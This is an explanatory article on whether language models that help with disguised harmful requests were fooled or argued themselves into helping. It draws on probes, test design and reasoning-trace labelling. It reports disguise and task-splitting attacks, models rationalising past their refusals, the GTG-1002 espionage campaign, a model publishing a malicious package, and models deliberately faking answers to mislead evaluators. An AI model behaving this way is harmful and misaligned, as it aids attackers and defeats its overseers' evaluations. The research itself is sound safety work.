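# Deceived or complicit: telling whether a language model misread a disguised harmful request or argued itself into helping

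## Two ways a model comes to help with a disguised harmful request

Large language models write text in reply to requests, and the companies that build them train them to refuse requests that would help someone do serious harm. Users who want that help anyway often disguise what they are asking for. A *disguised request* serves a harmful end but looks harmless because the user has worded it as something else, added a story about who they are, or split it into parts that look harmless one at a time. When a model helps with such a request, it may have missed the danger, or it may have noticed the danger and helped anyway.

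A request for help making an improvised weapon can be disguised as a maths exercise in which the solver has to find the best shape under some constraints. One model solves the exercise, and nothing in its working marks it as dangerous. Another model first notes that the object is a weapon, then supposes that the user is probably a novelist doing research, which the user never said, and solves the exercise too. Someone who saw only the answers couldn't tell the models apart.

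Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) produced something close to this in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answer harmful requests whenever they were rewritten as maths problems. They did the same to versions of the model first trained on a written constitution, a short set of rules that included one against helping anyone cause serious harm. All of the models ended up giving harmful answers at about the same rate, but their reasoning differed. In the constitution-trained models, 92% of the harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules didn't cover the request, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The figure was 34% for gpt-oss-20b without the constitution, which often seemed to treat the request as a routine optimization problem. The researchers deliberately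 trained these models to give in, and reasoning that contains no excuse doesn't prove that nothing inside the model registered the danger. Still, the gap is large for models that behaved almost identically.

In *deceived compliance*, a model helps without its reasoning or activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) registering that the request is dangerous, although the context contains cues that it is. In *complicit compliance*, the model's reasoning or activations do register the danger, and it helps anyway. Other researchers have made a similar distinction. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), a study of reasoning models, separates failures to identify harm from cases where the model assesses the risk and then overrides its assessment. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for labelling harmful steps in a model's reasoning, includes the category "intent rationalization", in which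 the model settles on a charitable view of who is asking and uses that view as its reason to proceed.

Most people who ask about poisons or lock-picking have ordinary reasons, so a model has to give some users the benefit of the doubt to be useful. In the novelist case, though, the model was complicit because it had already recognized a weapon in the request and the user had offered nothing to explain it.

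### Being able to see the harm, seeing it, and acting on it

People who say that a model "knew" a request was harmful may mean that it would have called the request harmful if someone had asked, that it registered the harm during the run in which it helped, or that recognizing the harm influenced what it wrote.

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested reasoning models that developers had trained further on subjects such as mathematics and code. The harmful requests had no disguise, and the models supplied the excuses themselves. When the researchers added a question asking whether each request was safe or unsafe, the models correctly answered "unsafe" 95–99% of the time, so they had the ability to recognize harm. In more than 85% of the cases where a model reasoned its way past its own safeguards, its reasoning also correctly said that the request was harmful or illegal, which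 shows that it had registered the harm. Yet the same models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95% of the requests, depending on the model.

A model that correctly judges a request harmful when asked directly has the knowledge to recognise the harm, but it may not have used that knowledge while answering the request. Overlooking this difference is the easiest mistake to make. A question about safety prompts the model to look for danger, and it had no such prompt while working on what was presented as a maths exercise. Similarly, a person proofreading a letter for spelling can miss that it is libellous, then see it at once when a colleague asks.

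How much a model's recognition of harm influences its answer is also a matter of degree. In one answer that Yong and Bach print, the model opens by calling the request illegal and unethical and then gives a step-by-step guide. The recognition affected the text but didn't lead to a refusal.

### Cases that fit neither label

Sometimes nothing in the context suggests harm. If a user splits a harmful project across many separate conversations, and in one of them asks only for a script that sorts a spreadsheet, the model that writes the script has read the request correctly. A careful person given the same text could not have done better. Any failure belongs to whoever could have seen all the conversations together.

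A model can also miss a cue because it lacks the knowledge to interpret it. A request might mention a substance that specialists know is hazardous, but a small model may never have learned about the hazard. Asking about the hazard directly, without the disguise, tests for this. A deceived model will then identify the harm, but one that lacks the knowledge still won't.

A model is hard to classify when it recognizes that a request is dangerous and then convinces itself otherwise. Yong and Bach measured how harmful one model represented a request to be after each sentence of its reasoning. The measurement fell after a sentence that supplied an innocent excuse, but it hardly changed when they had the model regenerate that sentence until it contained no excuse. By the time such a model begins its answer, its internal state may look much like that of a model that never noticed the danger. A researcher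 who measures only at that point will classify the model as deceived, even though it recognized the danger earlier and argued itself into helping.

| Case | Cue of harm in the context | Recognises the harm when asked in plain words | Registers the harm while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived compliance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complicit compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No cue available | No | Nothing to recognise | No |
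| Missing knowledge | Yes | No | No |
| Recognition talked down | Yes | Yes | At first, then less or not at all |

### How researchers look inside a model

The most accessible evidence is the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, which is the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. But the trace can omit or misstate what drove the answer, so researchers also examine the model's internal computation.

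A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of *layers*, typically a few dozen. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called its *activations*. Each layer updates a token's list using information from the tokens before it, so the list at the last token of a request can reflect the whole request.

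A *probe* is a small classifier that reads one property from those numbers. Researchers collect activations for requests labelled harmful or harmless, fit the classifier to tell the two sets apart, and then run it on new requests. Its score for each new request is a *harm reading*.

A *direction* gives a harm reading by even simpler means. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, average the activations of harmful requests, average those of harmless requests, and subtract:

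*v* = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

The result *v* is an arrow that points from the harmless examples towards the harmful ones. To assess a new request with activations *h*, one can measure how far *h* lies along the arrow, which is the projection (*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (4, 1) while harmless ones averaged (1, 1). The arrow is then (3, 0). A new request at (3, 5) lands at 3 along the arrow, nearer to the harmful average at 4 than to the harmless average at 1, so it counts as harmful. Its second number makes no difference, even though it is far from anything in either set. The arrow captures only what separated the original examples, so if the harmful ones also happened to contain more alarming vocabulary, it may partly be measuring vocabulary.

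Researchers use *steering* to find out what a direction does. While the model runs, they replace *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the change, and watch whether the output changes. If adding the harm direction makes the model treat a harmless request as harmful, the direction affects whether the model treats requests as harmful and doesn't merely correlate with the labels. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal has a different direction from harm, so researchers need to measure the *refusal signal* separately.

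### What "believes" and "knows" mean here

Here, saying that a model believes, knows or notices something means that it has a state that someone can measure and that affects what it does. Zhao and colleagues use "belief" in roughly this way. They measure a model's belief that a request is harmful by how much more closely its activations resemble the average harmful example than the average harmless one, across all layers. By that measure, some persuasive rewordings made models believe a harmful request was harmless. With other disguises, models sometimes accepted a request that they still believed was harmful.

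Philosophers usually require more than a number before they call a model's internal state a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants for the sake of argument that models have internal states that represent the world, but points out that not every such state is a belief. Beliefs are judged by whether they are true, and knowledge is a true belief that is especially well supported. A state that tracked "requests of the sort that people refuse" might be very useful to a model without being a belief that anything is harmful. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy (it tends to match the facts), coherence (it is consistent across related claims), uniformity (it works the same way across subjects) and use (the model draws on it when producing output).

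Use is the difficult condition to establish for complicit compliance. If the harm reading is high and the model helps anyway, a sceptic can say that the researcher merely found a pattern left by the input, which no later step of the computation used, and that the model didn't know anything. The steering results of Zhao and colleagues partly answer this objection. When they pushed harmless requests along the harm direction and asked whether the request could cause harm, the models began to switch their answer from no to yes. The state evidently affects how a model judges a request, even if it doesn't always affect the decision to refuse. Whether it amounts to belief in the full sense is an open question, but choosing a safeguard doesn't require an answer.

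### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real case of a disguised request on a large scale. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected an operation that ran largely on Claude Code, its coding agent. The company attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

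The operators posed as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. (In Anthropic's shorter web summary, they instead told Claude that it worked for such a firm.) They also built a framework that split the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate in isolation, and gave these to separate instances of Claude without the wider malicious context.

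Anthropic describes this as trickery, but for many of the tasks even "deceived" may be too strong, because an instance that saw only one routine scan had no cue to miss. Other tasks are harder to excuse. Anthropic also reports that Claude kept its operational context across sessions that lasted several days, and that in the later phases it harvested credentials, created a persistent backdoor account and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. A hired tester might do some of that. But it would be strange for a defensive test to require sorting a client's private data by its value to a spy, and an instance given that task surely had a cue. It may have missed the cue, or noticed it and relied on the cover story anyway. An outsider can't tell which, because neither document contains a reasoning trace from the campaign or any measurement of activations.

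What to fix depends on whether the instances were deceived or complicit. If they were deceived, a safeguard that acts on the model's own representation of harm would have had nothing to detect, and the defender would have needed to look across tasks and accounts. Circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's output when its activations resemble those for known harmful content, are one such safeguard. If the instances were complicit, the model already represented the harm, and a safeguard could have detected it. Anthropic banned the accounts, improved its cyber-focused classifiers and started prototyping early detection of autonomous attacks. Those steps are reasonable in either case, but they don't show which failure occurred.

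A later episode shows that a model's own statements can be poor evidence on their own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security tests in which a misconfiguration let Claude models attack real systems. The prompt wrongly said that there was no internet access, but nobody had disguised a harmful request. One model, Claude Mythos 5, reasoned early on that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that everything was simulated, and published the package. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed this, but it was much more skeptical in a later assessment. The environment had offered clear evidence that the internet was real, and the model's actions were consistent with its knowing so. It still took offensive actions when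 researchers edited the transcript to make it plainer that the internet was real.

According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic conceded it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic based its new diagnosis on re-runs from the transcripts, tests outside the context of the incident and the model's activations. It has published no comparable analysis of GTG-1002.

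## Assembling test cases that can separate the two

A model's answer to one disguised request can't show whether the model was deceived or complicit, because the researcher has nothing to compare it with. A usable test case has three requests. The *plain request* asks openly for something harmful, the *disguised request* asks for the same thing under a cover, and the *matched benign request* asks for something harmless but is as close as possible to the disguised one in topic, wording and length. If the disguised request presents a weapon as a maths exercise, the plain request asks how to make the weapon, and the matched benign request sets the same exercise about a garden trowel.

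### The plain request

The researcher first checks that the model refuses the plain request. If the model helps when asked openly, its help with the disguised version isn't evidence that the disguise fooled it.

Models often don't refuse requests, even ones written to be dangerous. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 rewrite exam questions about hazardous knowledge to make them more unsafe. They kept 4,042 questions on which several capable models agreed about the answer. A safety-trained Claude model refused only 1,227 of these, fewer than a third. After keeping only the refused questions and filtering them for difficulty, the researchers asked a range of models the 50 remaining biology questions directly. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly, more because it refused than because it didn't know the answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro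 answered 64.7% correctly. A set of requests that works for testing one model may therefore be useless for another, so researchers have to check whether each model they test refuses the requests.

The researcher next checks whether the model can recognise the harm at all, since a model that lacks the knowledge would otherwise look deceived. The researcher shows it the full context, including the disguised request and what the result would be used for, and asks whether helping could cause harm. This check takes place in a fresh conversation so that the question can't alert the model during the test.

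### The disguised request and its benign twin

Before running the disguised request, the researcher should write down which words reveal the harm. Someone who already knows the goal will read hints of it into harmless wording, so it helps to have someone who doesn't know it read the request and say whether anything looks wrong. If a careful reader finds nothing, the model had no cue to miss, and the case can't count as deceived compliance.

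The matched benign request shows how much of the model's reaction comes from the harm. Suppose a probe gives the weapon exercise a harm reading of 3.0, well above its usual reading for harmless requests. Whether this may indicate complicity depends on the reading for the trowel exercise. If that is 2.9, the probe is mostly responding to something the two exercises share, such as the constraints or the talk of cutting edges. If it is 0.5, there is a real difference to explain. The same comparison works for reasoning traces. If a model writes "I should check whether this is safe" before every engineering problem, that sentence isn't evidence that it recognized the weapon.

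It's better to write several benign versions of each disguised request, since any one of them will differ from it in accidental ways.

### Several answers to each request

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal in one run and help in the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three samples per prompt. The randomness depends on a setting called temperature. Answers flipped at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, the most stable setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

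Three samples are enough to show what a model usually does, but they often miss rarer behaviour. If a model helps with the plain request one time in five, three samples will all be refusals about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). With ten samples, that falls to about 11%. If the disguised request also gets help one time in five, the disguise has had no effect, but a researcher who saw three refusals of the plain request would wrongly credit the disguise when the model helped with the disguised one.

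The model may also detect the danger in one run and miss it in another. So the researcher should run all three versions at the same temperature, keep the reasoning trace and activations for every run, and judge each run separately.

### Alarming words, length and style

A model, like a probe, can learn to react to alarming words alone. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). They cover ten types, including figures of speech, violence in video games and historical events. For contrast, it adds 200 unsafe questions made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, such as replacing "a Python process" with "a person".

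With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues blamed "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model reacted to certain words rather than to the meaning of the whole question. The models they tested are long out of date, but the questions are still a good check on a harm probe, which should score the unsafe question in each pair well above the safe one.

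A probe that fails this check can lead to either wrong verdict. Disguises tend to avoid alarming words, so a probe that has learned vocabulary instead of harm will give many disguised requests a low harm reading, and the researcher will conclude that the model was deceived. If a disguise keeps one alarming word, the same probe will give a high reading, and the model will look complicit. The trowel version of the weapon exercise is therefore not quite enough, because it removes the weapon's name along with the harm. A second benign version could keep the name but ask something innocent, such as how a museum should label and store the object.

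Every question in XSTest is a single English sentence, so it can't rule out effects of length or style. A disguised request may run to several paragraphs and include a story about the user's job. The benign version should have the same story, layout and approximate length, since a probe's score can shift with phrasing alone. If the disguise says that the user is a novelist, the benign version should come from a novelist too. Otherwise a difference between the two might show only how the model treats novelists. Röttger and colleagues also caution that a test like theirs can reveal a weakness but can't prove a general strength, so a probe that passes this kind of test has only avoided one known error.

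### Requests divided into harmless-looking parts

Requests that a user splits into parts need their own class, because a model that reads a part as benign has made no mistake if that part contains no cue. The researcher has to establish whether the parts are free of cues.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tried to establish this for DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful office and computing tasks, such as tampering with audit records or stealing data. They began with 101 hand-written plans in which each step depended on earlier ones, so that no single step completed the harm. They built the tasks from these plans, then had GPT-4o divide the tasks into 1,522 parts, about six per task.

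Three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, checked the parts. Each guard received one part at a time, without the overall task or the neighbouring parts. Averaged over three temperatures, Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of the parts benign, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and Granite Guardian 97.0%. One person also labelled a random sample of 150 parts and agreed with Llama Guard 4 on 94.7% of them, Qwen3Guard on 98.7% and Granite Guardian on 97.3%.

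This is a decent check, though it leaves some doubt about individual tasks. Each guard classified all but about 40 to 53 of the parts as benign. If each of those remaining parts belonged to a different task, as many as a fifth of the tasks would contain a part with a possible cue. Guards are also poor at judging isolated parts. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 one part from a dangerous question and one from a permitted question, it ranked the part from the dangerous question as more suspicious only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For ordinary jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get past a model's safety training), the figure was 71%. The result therefore relies heavily on the human check, in which one person read a tenth of the parts.

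Kothamasu and colleagues then gave each task to seven AI agents, once as a whole and once in parts. They cleared the conversation between parts, so an agent could connect them only through the changes it had left in files, databases and other services. A task counted as completed only if the result passed every check.

| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, in parts | Completed, whole task | Completed, in parts |
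|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Six of the seven agents refused whole tasks at high rates, which confirms that the plain versions work as plain requests. Qwen3-Coder-30B did not, so its results are little evidence of how division affects a model that would otherwise refuse. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than the small models from the same companies, but refusal was not the main reason. Across the seven agents, refusals accounted for at most 32.1% of the divided tasks that fell short of full completion, and in the rest the agent tried and got something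 wrong.

The completion rates don't measure how often the agent was deceived, because in most of these runs nothing in its instructions was harmful. In some runs, though, the agent may have seen a cue elsewhere. The guards saw only the text of each part, but the agent could also open a file left over from an earlier part that revealed the purpose. To classify such a run, the researcher has to check everything the agent read. If there was a cue, that part is a disguised request in its own right and needs its own plain and benign versions. If there wasn't, the run belongs under "no cue available", and preventing the harm would require monitoring across linked requests.

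Activations don't solve this problem. Brown and colleagues plotted the activations of Llama-3-8B on a two-dimensional map. Jailbreak prompts landed near questions that models refuse, while most parts of the split questions landed near questions that models answer. Splitting a question into more parts moved them further towards the benign side. Such maps distort distances, so the result is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if the model read harmless text as harmless, so a low harm reading on one part is not a sign of a fault.

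### Deciding whether the model really helped

Each answer now needs a score. Röttger and colleagues used three labels: full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where the model both declines and helps. Partial refusals matter here because a model that calls a request dangerous and then carries on may be complicit. Automatic scoring tends to miss them. GPT-4 recognised hardly any when it applied the same three labels. A simpler method that searched for stock refusal phrases wrongly counted GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal, because the reply began by saying sorry about the hamster.

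Answers that only appear to help are a harder problem. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studies models that respond to harmful requests with deliberately faulty instructions. In one example, QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, explains how to synthesise chemicals that don't exist.

These faked answers make models look more complicit than they are. A model has to recognise a request as harmful before it decides to sabotage the answer, so its harm reading will be high and the text will look like compliance. A researcher would expect the same pattern from a model that knowingly helped, but this model withheld the help. Researchers therefore need to remove faked answers from the data before judging whether a model was deceived or complicit.

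The study first measured how willing models are to fake. More than 80 models received openly harmful requests, with instructions to give up one of three values: honesty by faking an answer, helpfulness by refusing, or harmlessness by complying. The prompt included an example and an argument for each option, and each model reasoned before choosing. Some models often chose to fake, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. The rate of faking didn't reliably track general capability (the correlation across 41 models was 0.21, which could easily be chance), and it differed among models from the same company. Since the prompt offered faking as an option, these rates don't show how often models fake unprompted.

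Next, the researchers told the models to write fake harmful answers and gave the answers to eight automated judges of harmfulness. The fakes fooled all eight, including two designed to distinguish accurate answers from mere willingness to answer. The judges gave Claude 3 Opus's fakes an average harmfulness score of 0.93 out of 1. More capable models generally wrote more convincing fakes, so a better judge that sees only the text may not solve the problem for long.

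Probes did better. The researchers trained a probe on pairs of statements in which a model presented the same fact honestly or dishonestly, so that it detected dishonesty rather than harm. To test it, they needed answers that were wrong on purpose, so they used a version of the matched-request design. They wrote school maths problems in harmless and harmful versions and found the ones each model could solve in the harmless version. Then they told the model to fake its answers to the harmful version, so a wrong answer to a problem it could solve was very likely deliberate.

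The probe separated these wrong answers from correct ones with an F1 score of 96% for QwQ-32B, and 80% and 73% for two other models with 32 billion parameters. (F1 combines the share of fakes that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right.) The probe flagged at least 99.6% of faked answers to openly harmful requests in all three models, and less than 5% of ordinary answers to harmless requests.

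Those ordinary answers are an easy control because they differ from the fakes in harmfulness as well as honesty. A smaller experiment with 50 requests is more reassuring. The probe classified Qwen3-32B's answers as honest when an automated attack got genuinely harmful ones out of it, and classified 96% of its harmful-looking answers as fakes when it had been told to fake them. Steering also supports the probe. The researchers cut the share of deliberate wrong answers on the maths problems to 5% or raised it to 96% by pushing QwQ-32B's activations one way or the other along the probe's direction.

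In another experiment, they trained QwQ-32B to get harmful maths problems wrong without any instruction to do so. The model often mistook the problems for ordinary maths and answered them correctly, and the probe still distinguished the honest answers from the faked ones. Those correct answers look a lot like deceived compliance. The model had learned to sabotage harmful problems, and it helped with these because it apparently didn't see them as harmful.

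Researchers can't use the probe on every model. It scored only 8% for Qwen3-4B and 14% for Qwen3-8B, and it gave no useful signal for a model whose reasoning trace didn't reflect what it was doing. It also requires access to activations, which outsiders don't have for closed models. If a reasoning trace is available, another model can check it for signs of faking. GPT-5 did this about as well as the probe on the maths problems, probably because the models tended to write down their intention to deceive.

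Some goals make this easier because the result can be checked without trusting the model's text. About three-quarters of the checks in DecompBench were based on what had changed, such as whether a file had arrived or a database row existed, so a faked answer would fail them. With maths or code, the matched benign request also shows whether the model can do the work at all. Even if it can, a wrong answer to the disguised version could be an unintended mistake, because some disguises make models worse at the task. If neither the trace nor a probe can settle whether an answer was faked, the researcher should report it as unresolved and leave it out of the count of complicit cases.

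## Reading the reasoning trace

Once the faked answers are removed, the remaining runs are those in which the model really helped. If it is a reasoning model, each run comes with a reasoning trace, and the next step is to read the traces for signs that the model recognised the danger. General impressions of a trace are unreliable, however. A model may name a danger in its third sentence, work on the task for the next forty and add a warning at the end, and two readers can easily disagree about how to interpret that. Researchers therefore label each sentence separately by its function in the reasoning.

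### One label for each sentence

The benchmark *HarmThoughts* applies this method to 1,018 traces (56,931 sentences) from four open-weight reasoning models. The traces came from an earlier dataset whose creators had classed them as harmful or partly harmful. Each sentence gets one of 16 labels. Ten mark steps towards harm, such as overriding a refusal, planning the harmful task or advising on how to avoid detection. Three mark resistance: acknowledging a risk, proposing a safer alternative and citing a relevant rule. The other three are neutral and include filler and open-ended speculation about what the user wants.

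The label depends on a sentence's role in the trace, so the same words can get different labels. "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" is *risk acknowledgement* if the model goes on to refuse, but *performative safety*, a warning with no effect, if it goes on to help. A labeller therefore needs to see the whole trace. The difference between these two labels doesn't matter for telling deceived from complicit compliance, because in both cases the model has written that the activity is illegal.

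### Overriding the harm and explaining it away

The benchmark's most useful distinction is between two ways a model gets past a safety rule. In *refusal suppression*, the model recognises that it should refuse but overrides that judgement. In *constraint reframing*, it argues that the request is acceptable, for instance because it is theoretical or educational, so it has no judgement against helping to override.

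A model working on the weapon disguised as a maths exercise might write any of these sentences:

- "This is a weapon and I shouldn't help with it, but the user only needs the measurements."
- "This is only a geometry problem, so the rule about weapons doesn't apply."
- "This is only a geometry problem."

The sentence with "I shouldn't help" is refusal suppression, which is about the strongest evidence of complicity a trace can contain. The one that mentions the rule is constraint reframing, but it is still evidence of complicity, because a model is unlikely to mention a rule about weapons unless it has connected the exercise with weapons. Most of the excuses that Khursheed and colleagues found in their constitution-trained models were of this kind.

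"This is only a geometry problem" is much harder to classify when it appears alone, because a model could write it after talking itself out of its worries or without ever having had any. A labeller who knows that the exercise describes a weapon will be tempted to call the sentence reframing because it seems to explain the harm away, but a deceived model would not have seen any harm to explain.

Disguised requests make the trace harder to interpret because they often supply a harmless reason for the request. *HarmThoughts* lists phrases like "for educational purposes" as signs of reframing. If the user said that the request was for a course and the model repeats it, the model may simply have believed the user. The same phrase is stronger evidence that the model argued itself into helping when the user never mentioned a course.

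The benchmark's rule of thumb for separating refusal suppression from mere risk acknowledgement is to look for a word such as "but", "however" or "still" that turns the sentence towards helping. The test is useful but doesn't settle every case. One printed example of refusal suppression begins "Wait, but" and concludes that the content may be okay "within the constraints of a story", which looks at least as much like reframing.

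| Label | What the sentence does | Sentences in *HarmThoughts* | How well it shows that the model recognised the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk acknowledgement | Notes a possible harm and leaves it there | 2,919 | Well |
| Refusal suppression | Recognises a reason to refuse and overrides it | 296 | Very well |
| Performative safety | Adds a warning while helping | 678 | Well, unless the model adds the same warning to harmless answers |
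| Intent rationalization | Settles on an innocent motive for the user | 780 | Fairly well if the model invented the motive, poorly if the user supplied it |
| Constraint reframing | Argues that the request is acceptable | 660 | Poorly, unless the sentence names the harm or the rule |

Explicit overrides are rare in these counts. Even in traces that had gone wrong, the models acknowledged a risk about ten times for every sentence in which they overrode a refusal. Searching only for sentences like "I should refuse, but" would miss many models that mentioned the danger and carried on without arguing about it.

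### How well people and programs apply the labels

The benchmark's eight annotators were chosen from twelve candidates after scoring above 60% on a screening test. They worked in two groups of four and labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces. Agreement within the groups, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect), was 0.74 and 0.80. That is good agreement for labels this fine, though it comes from screened annotators who worked from written rules for telling similar labels apart.

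Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full set using the request, the whole trace and some of the hand-labelled examples. Other detectors' scores on this benchmark therefore measure how closely they agree with Claude's labels.

They agreed only moderately, as measured by macro-F1, which computes an F1 score for each of the 16 labels and averages them, so a rare label like refusal suppression counts as much as a common one. Of the models that the researchers used without further training, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 0.56. A small Llama model that they trained on the benchmark reached 0.64. The Llama model labelled 77% of sentences correctly, but that figure overstates how well it handles the full range of labels, because 39% of all sentences share one label, supplying harmful knowledge.

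Methods that read the models' activations scored about 0.25 to 0.50 on the full set of 16 labels, and about 0.70 to 0.85 when the researchers merged the labels into harmful and safe. A detector that is good at spotting harmful reasoning may therefore still be unable to tell an override from a reframing. These detectors were at a disadvantage because they classified each sentence without the rest of the trace, and some labels depend on what comes before or after. A labeller that is given the whole trace may do better, but for now a person should check any label on which a verdict depends.

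### How often models argue themselves into helping

Yong and Bach used a simpler scheme with one label, for *self-jailbreaking* sentences, in which a model gives itself a reason to help with something harmful. They tested nine reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the 313 harmful prompts in the StrongReject benchmark. The models these were built from gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the prompts before reasoning training, and to 60–95% afterwards. A mostly unhelpful answer still counted as unsafe if it gave away one real detail.

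GPT-5 labeled the self-jailbreaking sentences in the traces. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers followed a trace with at least one such sentence. The models don't seem to have copied these excuses from their training data. Yong and Bach searched the open training set of one model family, s1.1, and found none of the typical phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical".

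The researchers checked GPT-5's labels against 250 traces they annotated by hand, nearly 8,300 sentences in all. GPT-5 was right about 93.9% of the traces it flagged as containing self-jailbreaking (precision), and it flagged 93.0% of the traces that did contain it (recall). Its F1 score on individual sentences was 89.7%.

Those are good results, but precision would fall in a set where self-jailbreaking was rarer. The study's later experiments used 102 hand-annotated cases of self-jailbreaking. If those were all the positive cases among the 250 traces, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 6 of the other 148, or 4%. If a researcher had 1,000 traces from disguised requests and only 50 contained self-jailbreaking, then at the same error rates GPT-5 would find about 47 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 40 of the rest. Only a little more than half of its flags would be right. Anyone who uses a judge like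 this on disguised requests should measure its error rates on them first.

The finding that models correctly noted the harm in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases partly follows from how self-jailbreaking was defined. GPT-5's instructions defined a self-jailbreaking sentence as one where the model "clearly understands that the request is harmful" and rationalises helping anyway.

The study's prompts weren't disguised, so it provides strong evidence that models sometimes argue themselves into helping, but very little evidence about how often they are deceived.

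Between 40% and 80% of the unsafe answers followed a trace in which GPT-5 found no excuse. The requests were openly harmful and the models could classify nearly all of them correctly, so they are unlikely to have misread so many. In some traces the models may have mentioned the harm without arguing about it, and in others they may never have mentioned it. A trace without an excuse is therefore poor evidence that a model was deceived.

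A model can also write an excuse for helping in its trace and still refuse. After Yong and Bach added some safety reasoning examples to one model's training, it refused most harmful prompts, but about 37% of its safe answers still followed traces with self-jailbreaking sentences.

### Sorting traces from disguised prompts

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* comes closer to the question of disguise because it uses 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection covering many tactics for getting past safety training. It assigns each unsafe trace to one of four types. In *warning*, the model assumes that adding a caution makes it safe to provide the harmful content. In *benign reframing*, it recognises the risk and then reinterprets the user's intent as innocent. In *logical fallacy*, it detects possible harm but gets caught in a contradiction in the request. In the fourth type, which the study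 calls *harm identification*, the model fails to recognise the harm.

| Model | Warning | Benign reframing | Logical fallacy | Harm not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 52.1% | 42.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| DS-Llama-70B | 45.7% | 47.9% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.7% | 38.6% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.1% | 37.3% | 1.7% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.5% | 36.3% | 2.2% | 8.6% |

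These results suggest that deceived compliance is rare even when prompts are designed to get past a model's defences, and that most failures are complicit, but they may understate how often models are deceived. The study classed between 96% and nearly 100% of responses as unsafe, yet elsewhere it reports an attack success rate of only 38.8% for Qwen3-8B on WildJailbreak, so the percentages may reflect a very strict standard for what counts as unsafe. A judge that already rates a trace as unsafe may also label any charitable sentence as benign reframing, even when the model simply believed the cover story, and so count deceived cases as complicit.

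The researchers compared their judge with two human experts, and its labels for the types correlated with theirs at 0.83 and 0.85. Correlation is an odd measure here because it is meant for quantities. For types with no natural order, it depends on how someone numbers them, so it doesn't translate into an error rate. More reassuringly, the disagreements were mostly between logical fallacy and benign reframing. The model has recognised the risk in both, so confusing them wouldn't change a verdict of complicity.

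The names of the types are easy to confuse with the labels in *HarmThoughts*. "Warning" corresponds closely to performative safety. "Benign reframing", despite its name, is closer to intent rationalization than to constraint reframing, because it concerns the user's motives. Unlike constraint reframing, it also requires that the model first recognised the risk. A high reported rate of "reframing" could therefore mean clear complicity or something much more ambiguous, depending on the paper's definition.

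Only the scheme that labels whole traces has a category for missing the harm. No single sentence can show that a model missed the harm, so a labeller can judge this only by reading the whole trace and finding no sign that the model noticed it.

Yong and Bach divide the excuses more finely. They sorted 100 self-jailbreaking traces from five models by hand, using six types: benign intent, a hypothetical situation, good outcomes, legal exceptions, educational purposes and fiction. The first three were among the most common. Yong and Bach have no type for warnings, which makes sense because a warning isn't a reason to think the request is acceptable. The six types are useful for disguised requests because they resemble the cover stories that users invent, so a researcher can check whether the user had already offered the model's excuse.

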